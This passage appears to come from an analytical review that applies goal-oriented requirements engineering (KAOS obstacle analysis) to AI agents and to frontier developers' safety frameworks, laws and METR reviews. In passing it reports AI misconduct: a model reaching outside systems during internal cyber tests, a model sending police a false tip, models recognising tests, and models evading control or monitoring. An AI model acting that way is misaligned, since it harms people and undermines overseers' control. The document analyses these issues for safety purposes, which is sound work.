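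After removing duplicates, the team had 557 goals, of which 499 were about what the system should do. They classified 203 of those as assumptions about the environment and chose 30 of the rest for a prototype. Trained models handled 15 of the 30, ordinary software handled 13, and investigators handled two.

Assigning goals to trained models proved difficult. Alrajeh and colleagues trace this to several assumptions in KAOS that didn't hold:

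| KAOS assumes that | In the project | Proposed addition to KAOS |
|---|---|---|
| engineers can refine goals without looking at data | terms such as "high harm" stayed vague until the team could tie them to labelled passages of text | A link from each leaf goal to the data it needs |
| a party can either observe something or not | a model could recognise something only if the text showed it clearly enough and there were enough examples to learn from | A test of whether the available data allow a model to take on the goal |
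| an operation has a definite result | a model returned a probability | Thresholds for measured performance |

The first row affects everything else. The team often had to revise a goal because no data set contained what it referred to, or because there were too few examples. They labelled almost 200,000 passages in 339 cases, and a trained model still couldn't meet some of the goals.

The last row is about *recall*, the share of real instances that a model finds, and *precision*, the share of its findings that are correct. Alrajeh and colleagues give example thresholds of at least 0.85 for recall and 0.75 for precision. They publish results for three features that models had to recognise in text. For one feature, with 664 labelled examples, the better model had a recall of 0.78, which would fail the example threshold. For another, with only 72 examples, a model that learns logical rules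 reached a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.83.

One case study considered a missed suspect worse than a false lead, but recorded recall as a soft goal. A soft goal can be used to choose between two models, but thresholds are needed to show that the better one is good enough.

The study's main gap is that it reports no obstacle analysis, even though its introduction mentions wrongful arrests after police misused facial recognition. The design relies on an investigator to check every prediction and sign off before anyone acts on it. The obvious obstacle to start with would be that an investigator who has seen the tool be right a hundred times may stop checking. The project is good evidence that people can write a KAOS goal model for a system with trained models and identify unrealistic goals early, but it provides no evidence on whether the rest of the method would make such a system safer.

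### A gate that calculates regret

Almohammadi and colleagues started from obstacles and from AI agents. They wanted a rule, fixed before deployment, for when an agent may continue alone, when it should stop and reconsider, and when a person should take over. Their main example is an assistant that looks after elderly people.

The rule uses two signals. *Surprise* is on when the agent observes something that the goal model doesn't anticipate. *Regret* is a number between 0 and 1:

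regret = P × S / T, or 1 if this is larger

P stands for persistence and grows with n, the number of recent prompts from the agent:

P = 0.1 × e^(0.15n)

S measures how badly the person is responding. It combines L, how slow their responses are compared with what the agent expects, with R, how often they refuse, and A, how often they abandon a task:

S = 0.5L + 0.3R + 0.2A

T is a "trust buffer". It starts at 1, and after every action the agent multiplies it by (1 − 0.05 × regret). With the standard settings, the gate then works like this:

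| Regret | Surprise | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Off | Carries on |
| Below 0.6 | On | Becomes more cautious, asks for more information or notifies someone |
| From 0.6 to 0.8 | On or off | Interrupts the task or switches to a safe mode |
| 0.8 or more | On or off | Hands over to a person |

Surprise can't override a high regret, so the gate still works if the sensor behind the surprise signal fails.

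Almohammadi and colleagues define regret as a comparison between the action the agent chose and a better one, but the formula measures how much someone is ignoring or resisting the agent, without comparing any actions.

In their worked example, a resident takes 15 seconds to respond instead of 5, so L is 3 and S is 1.58. They calculate a regret of 0.27 after two unanswered prompts and 0.56 after five, assuming that T has fallen to 0.8 and then to 0.6. But T can lose at most 5% with each action, so if it starts at 1, it can't fall that far in so few prompts. Regret would then be only about 0.35 after five prompts and would first pass 0.6 at the ninth, which could be far too late if the resident has fallen. With the stricter settings they suggest where lives are at stake, the gate would react at the fourth prompt.

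They tested the gate in a simulation with 100 runs of 100 steps. At each step there was a 70% chance that the user resisted and a 20% chance of a surprise. They then froze the sensor, so that the surprise signal stayed off, and compared three versions:

| Version | Runs that ended in silent failure | Average step of the first intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The full gate | 0% | 4.1 |
| The gate with T fixed | 34% | 28.7 |
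| Surprise signal only | 96% | 72.0 |

Almohammadi and colleagues report that the full gate detects risk 17.5 times faster than the version that uses only the surprise signal. But that version relied on the sensor they had frozen, so it was bound to do badly. A timer that interrupted every run at the fourth step would have been just as fast as the full gate.

The data are synthetic too. The simulation contains no falls or missed doses, only resistance, surprises and the numbers that the gate calculates from them. The paper reports no false alarms, but it counts an alarm as false only if regret was below the gate's own threshold. The paper acknowledges that this definition leaves out alarms in situations that were safe. There may be many of these, since the gate intervened at a third of all steps.

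The last part of the study used AgentHarm, a set of tasks in which someone asks an AI agent to use its tools for something harmful, such as fraud. Almohammadi and colleagues recorded how seven language models responded, then worked out where the gate would have stepped in. Refusals rose from 175 of 208 scenarios (84.1%) to 189 (90.9%) for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 95.5% to 100% for GPT-OSS-120B. The other five models refused less than 7% of the time, and the gate changed their rates by at most 0.6 percentage points. Almohammadi and colleagues conclude that the gate can strengthen a model's safety training but can't replace it.

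The evidence for this is weak. These tasks have no elderly resident who is slow to respond, so the paper redefined L as the seriousness of the type of harm and set it to 9.5 for cybercrime, 6 for fraud and 4 for breach of copyright. This in effect gave the gate the type of crime in each task, which a gate in real use would have to determine. Even with that information, the gate reacts slowly, given that a single tool call may be enough to do the damage. If R and A are zero, regret passes 0.6 at the second call for cybercrime, the fifth for fraud and the seventh for copyright.

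They also report no test on harmless tasks. A gate that refused everything would have scored 100% for every model, so a rise in refusals means little without a count of the legitimate tasks the gate would have blocked. An Avoid goal needs an Achieve goal next to it for the same reason.

The results for the five models that hardly changed are even harder to interpret. These models had no tools and answered in a chat, and a program searched their answers for phrases such as "I refuse". The program counted a reply as compliance even if the model said it had no access to the necessary tools. One model's refusal rate fell from 0.6% to zero, although a gate applied to a recording should only be able to add refusals.

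The number of scenarios is also in doubt. A refusal rate of 95.5% is impossible with 208 scenarios, because 198 refusals would be 95.2% and 199 would be 95.7%. It is possible with 176, which is also the total for 44 types of behaviour in four versions each.

Almohammadi and colleagues describe these results as initial evidence of feasibility, which seems right because engineers can calculate such a number from ordinary logs and agree on thresholds in advance. It is still unclear whether the number is closely related to danger.

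### Missing comparisons and missing users

None of the five studies compares obstacle analysis with another method on the same system. Lutz and colleagues used fault trees as an input, and Almohammadi and colleagues compared their gate mostly with other versions of it. The STPA studies of frontier AI lack such a comparison too. So nobody knows whether a team with a month would find more using obstacle analysis, STPA or a good checklist.

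A fair comparison would give several teams the same documents, all written before a known failure, and count how many of the later problems each team foresaw. The main difficulty is the number of teams. Suppose that one method finds 10 percentage points more of the problems on average, and that teams using the same method typically differ from their average by 15 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

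2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/10)² ≈ 35

teams. At a month per team, this comes to almost six years of work by a single team, which may be why nobody has done it. Planting known flaws in a small system would make each trial much shorter, but small systems are not where engineers most need help.

The studies also leave out frontier AI. The trained models that were assigned goals were a pedestrian detector and programs that recognise features in text. Each had a narrow task, and engineers could score its performance against labelled examples. The AgentHarm experiment used only recordings of general-purpose models' behaviour. None of the studies started from a catastrophe and derived requirements for the company that trains the model.

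There is some evidence of industrial use, most of it old. In 2000 van Lamsweerde and Letier were still planning trials on industrial projects. By 2004 van Lamsweerde could draw on several such projects, and he gave a figure of three to eight person-months of requirements work for a medium-sized project, which Lutz and colleagues cite. So organisations have invested in KAOS, but this account comes from the method's main developer, and the figure covers all requirements work without showing how much went into obstacles.

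Alrajeh and colleagues write that evidence of goal-oriented methods in practice remains limited for systems with trained models. They mention earlier research in which students learned to apply KAOS to AI systems, though only to gather requirements. In 2025 Letier and van Lamsweerde published a retrospective on obstacle analysis in the same journal as their longer 2000 paper, and both Bennaceur and colleagues and Almohammadi and colleagues cite the retrospective. These publications show that researchers are still interested in the method, but not whether it is worth its cost to a company.

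Lutz and colleagues started with the project's existing safety documents and picked the two subsystems that worried people most. For each proposed safeguard, they asked who could observe what it needs, who could control it, and whether it existed yet. They did this without drawing a complete goal graph or proving anything. An AI developer could do the same with the safeguards in its published framework.

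## How well the method fits frontier safety frameworks

Most frontier safety frameworks already reason backward to some extent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers. (METR is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley that tests frontier models.) The first element they share is the *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards. Every such threshold relies on a claim about the world:

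Harm ⇒ ModelAboveThreshold

If a model must be above the threshold to contribute to the harm, models below it can't contribute by any path. This is the milestone pattern in reverse, with an ability as the milestone. Above the threshold, the formula offers no protection, so preventing the harm depends on the safeguards. A framework therefore needs to show both that only models above the threshold can contribute to the harm and that the safeguards for those models are enough.

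### From severe harm to safeguards

Google DeepMind's thresholds come closest to this formula. When the company introduced its framework in May 2024, it said it studies the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimal ability a model needs to play a part in that harm. The current version is 3.1 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). Google DeepMind (2025) adds that its assessments include a systematic search for risks and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must approve a documented safety case before the company deploys a model broadly. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but criticizes it for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

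Meta's 2025 framework defined a catastrophic outcome too vaguely for the definition to be applied. In April 2026, Meta replaced it with a broader framework, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* still begins from catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that might lead to them, but it now sets its thresholds by whether a model would "substantially contribute" to any of these scenarios.

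This is better than the old wording, "uniquely enable". If two companies release equally helpful models, neither uniquely enables an attack, because the attackers could use the other, but both may contribute substantially. The scenarios may still be incomplete.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines its unacceptable outcome, severe harm, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if there is a plausible causal path from it to severe harm and tests can measure it. The testing condition is practical, but it excludes any danger that nobody can measure yet.

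OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each ability it tracks. It doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold in September 2026. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

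OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law, has a much lower bar than its Preparedness Framework. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that it sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would count under this framework but not under the Preparedness Framework, so engineers could derive different requirements from each. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but the company was already rewriting it in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

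Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force as version 3.4 since 8 July, has four thresholds. They concern models that can

- help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons,
- stand in for the rare experts who could develop new ones,
- sabotage important work that people rely on them for, or
- automate research in fields such as AI itself.

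For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and, separately, what the whole industry should do. It doesn't promise to meet the industry standard if other developers don't, because it thinks the world could become less safe if one developer paused while careless ones carried on.

Under the industry standard, a developer should usually make a "strong argument" that a particular harm won't happen. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed specific controls, which Anthropic now considers too rigid for future models. The change brings the policy closer to a derivation, because an argument needs a conclusion, while a company can implement a list of controls without knowing what they are for. But Anthropic doesn't define how strong an argument must be. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company can also change the policy at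 any time, so readers mostly have to trust it.

### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of ability. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and how they investigate misalignment incidents.

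By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a review before each change of stage. A model starts in research, where containment is the main protection. It may then move to use by staff, with alignment tests and close monitoring, and finally to public release, with further protection against misuse. In KAOS terms, the review is a required precondition for moving model m to stage s:

Moved(m, s) ⇒ CaseApproved(m, s)

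Reviewing each stage separately makes sense because the assumptions change. For example, a safety case for staff use that relies on only employees being able to send text to the model has to be redone before release, when that will no longer be true.

The precondition is useful only if reviewers have a standard for rejecting a case, and an aspiration doesn't provide one. A review before staff use also comes too late to prevent accidents during research. The model that reached outside systems in August, for example, was unreleased and undergoing internal cyber tests. That is a good reason to require documentation before a training run continues, as the September guidelines recommend.

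### Five questions for each framework

The table compares the four developers' public documents with what a derivation would need.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the outcome stated? | In words, with COVID-19 as the yardstick for new weapons | Yes, in deaths and dollars, but with two different limits | As severe harm | As catastrophic outcomes |
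| Does an argument link the threshold to it? | Partly: a reason for each threshold | Partly: a plausible causal path | Partly: the minimal ability that known paths require | Partly: scenarios that may be sufficient |
| Are assumptions listed with an owner? | Some assumptions, no owners | No | One assumption: that other developers adopt similar security | No |
| Are obstacles to the safeguards analysed? | Partly: attacks on filters and limits of monitoring | Partly: attacks on safeguards and reviews of incidents | Partly: in safety cases | Partly: in tests of safeguards |
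| Is there a pass or fail test? | For a few items | No: leaders judge whether the risk is low enough | No: an internal body judges the safety case | No: the company judges how much a model would contribute |

The frameworks give assumptions the least attention. The best attempt to state them is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which breaks the argument about misaligned models into eight claims. One claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is the domain-completeness premise. The other frameworks leave this premise unstated, but here anyone who doubts the argument can challenge it directly. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. To turn this into a list of assumptions that engineers could use, Anthropic would have to add who checks each item and when.

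The developers mostly look for obstacles by having people attack the safeguards. This can miss simpler failures, such as the one described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even skilled testers who try to get past a filter won't discover that it is switched off somewhere else. Someone who negated the leaf goal "every chat passes through the filter" would at least have had to ask which chats might not.

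### One commitment as a goal model

In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, also reports that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

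The policy allows a declaration based on expectations. A model meets the threshold if

FullReplacement ∨ ((ObservedDoubling ∨ ExpectedDoubling) ∧ PlausiblyFromAI)

FullReplacement means that models could do the work of all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling means that AI progresses as much in one year as it would have in two at the earlier rate. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9). PlausiblyFromAI means that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, so progress is likely to accelerate further.

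Including expected doublings in the trigger is sensible, because a developer that waits to observe the doubling has no time left to prepare. It is also one of Letier and van Lamsweerde's repairs for goals that depend on the future. But it lets Anthropic decide when the trigger is met, because nobody outside the company can observe what it expects, and the policy has no rule for when it *should* expect a doubling.

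What is the threshold meant to prevent? Anthropic writes that very fast research could threaten international security, upset the global balance of power, and make all the other threats in the policy develop very quickly. The top goal is therefore something like Avoid [CatastropheFromFastProgress]. The industry standard supplies three subgoals, and Anthropic's own plan supplies most of the measures:

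| Subgoal | Anthropic's planned measures | What the measures leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No user or thief, even with a state's backing, becomes much more likely to cause a catastrophe | Ambitious security research; a red team that finds more ways past the safeguards than outside bounty hunters do | Whether the research succeeds, and whether its results are in use in time |
| Malicious insiders, including the CEO, get no significant help | Logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for problems | Who must act on a warning about the CEO, and how fast |
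| The models have no dangerous goals, or are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own | Systematic assessments of how the models behave | Which results would count as failing |

This refinement is incomplete because the top goal can fail while all three subgoals hold. For example, a rival government might attack a country with much faster AI research because it fears that the country will soon dominate it. This could happen even if no user misused the model, no insider betrayed the company, and the model behaved perfectly. The cause would be the disruption to the balance of power that Anthropic mentions. To close this gap, the policy would need a subgoal about how governments react, which a single company could treat only as an assumption.

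The step from measures to subgoals also has gaps. Anthropic could keep its commitment by carrying out every alignment assessment it plans, but if it found that the model was dangerous, the subgoal would not be met. Checking van Lamsweerde's completeness condition quickly reveals this kind of gap, because "the team completed an assessment" doesn't entail anything about the model.

Only the red-team measure has a clear test. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system to attack its filters for biological weapons and compared the system's findings with those of bounty hunters between April and September 2026. It recorded the goal as completed on 6 October. But the goal's purpose was to stay ahead of state-backed attackers. Matching hundreds of bounty hunters is evidence of this only if state-backed attackers don't use very different methods,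 which is another assumption that needs an owner.

The most important missing link is about timing. Planning ahead helps only if the safeguards are ready before the doubling happens:

ExpectedDoubling ⇒ ¬ObservedDoubling W SafeguardsReady

The policy contains no such goal. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make a strong argument for safety. Otherwise it may pause but doesn't have to. The target dates in its roadmap are public goals, not hard commitments.

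Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. The pause keeps new abilities away from outside users, which supports the subgoal about misuse. It doesn't by itself slow research inside the company, where the acceleration takes place.

Anthropic seems aware of this gap. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company is working on a policy framework for the speed of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws with speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. A speed limit is the kind of goal the formula calls for, provided someone can measure the speed of development.

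### What METR found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult that measurement is. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 is well inside this range, so it is unclear from the data whether an observed doubling has taken place. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

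METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.72 times its earlier level, compared with 1.9 times from all causes together. Under Anthropic's definition, the full 1.9 counts as long as AI plausibly contributed a large part of the increase.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest progress without significant help from AI, while METR's comparison uses progress between March 2024 and October 2025. If AI tools had already made research 20% faster in those months, the current rate would be 1.9 × 1.2 ≈ 2.3 times the unaided rate, which is above the threshold. A developer could therefore pass or fail its own test depending on an assumption about how useful AI was two years ago.

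Anthropic's public statements were more definite than its evidence. In its August report, it said publicly that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the private version that it might plausibly have exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

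METR had been more critical of the previous report, from February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR thought the sample size and questions made the survey weak evidence about the overall risk.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examines the argument with the eight claims. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. METR judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing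 from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the models lack strong hidden abilities, and this premise becomes harder to defend as models become more capable. If the argument had been drawn as a goal graph, anyone who tried removing the premise would have seen how much depends on it.

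The reviews also have limits as evidence. The October review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it removed nothing. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers know METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic could publish more of the argument's structure without revealing its research methods, though a list of open obstacles might also help attackers.

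### What the laws require

Lawmakers have taken the first step of a derivation by specifying the unacceptable outcome. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

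The law requires large developers to have frameworks that explain how they set and assess their thresholds, apply safeguards, and handle risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It leaves the method to the developer, so a company could comply by describing a threshold that nobody has connected to the 50 deaths.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. No other state required these audits when the governor signed the bill, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Audits are an advance, but an auditor can do little with a commitment that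 has no pass or fail test.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a derivation. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Signatories agree to:

1. identify systemic risks through a structured process that always covers four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
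2. develop scenarios for each risk;
3. model the pathways by which the risk could come about, and estimate its probability and severity;
4. decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria they have set in advance;
5. justify that decision in a report, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The last item is close to a list of obstacles to the safety argument. But the Code doesn't require a proof that the pathways are complete, or a responsible party for each assumption. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, gives developers a template. They can model pathways with a goal graph, STPA or a much looser discussion among experts.

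None of these four sets of rules requires developers to derive their safeguards from the outcome they are meant to prevent. California and the EU come close, but each has only one of the two things engineers would need. SB 53 has a definite outcome, and the Code has an analysis of pathways.

### Thresholds or derived requirements

Some safety specialists want AI developers to adopt structured hazard analysis from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins and colleagues, draws on safety-critical industries' long experience with safety cases. Mylius used STPA and found organisational problems that tests of a model alone would have missed. Thresholds can't reveal such problems, because they specify when to add safeguards but not how those safeguards might fail.

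The opposing view is that capability thresholds are sounder as long as the paths to harm are too numerous or too uncertain to model. Suppose there are a thousand ways to use an AI model to develop a pathogen, and analysts have thought of fifty. If all thousand require a model that can solve practical laboratory problems, a model that can't solve them is also harmless in the 950 cases the analysts missed. A search for obstacles would have to find those cases before it could offer the same protection.

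Detailed requirements also go out of date. When Anthropic dropped its fixed tests in 2024, it argued that they could miss emerging risks or be stricter than necessary. It revised its policy four times between April and July 2026 alone, a shorter period than the five months Google's STPA pilot took. A detailed diagram of a danger that nobody understands may also give a false sense of precision.

These are good arguments for thresholds, but they don't remove the need to model paths to harm. Saying that all thousand ways need this ability is a claim about every path, including the 950 that nobody has thought of. The claim is false if attackers can combine two models that are each below the threshold. It is also false for harms that require no unusual ability, such as when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip just by filling in a form.

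Developers can also change a threshold. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. It also says the new wording better matches the threat it worries about, which may be true. A published argument linking the threshold to the unacceptable outcome would let readers check whether the new wording still covers what the old wording did.

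The case for thresholds is also weaker for the most capable models. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. By August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's clearest tests no longer registered improvements. OpenAI has since announced a model at its Critical level, and Anthropic has declared that its research threshold has been met. Developers can no longer argue that such models lack the relevant abilities, so the safety argument has to be about safeguards.

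The two positions therefore mostly apply to different models. A threshold is the easier and probably the more reliable tool for deciding that a weak model needs no further analysis. Once a model has crossed the threshold, developers need to know which safeguard prevents which outcome, who is responsible for that safeguard and what would defeat it, and they can't learn this from another threshold.

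OpenAI and Anthropic now want mandatory national rules. OpenAI supports regulation based on capabilities, while Amodei's proposals start with risk assessments. OpenAI has also suggested that developers agree on shared limits and have adequate safeguards in place before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the limit or the test for passing. Engineers could derive the test by choosing an outcome that monitoring must prevent, then working out how quickly and how often a monitor would have to catch a model heading toward it.
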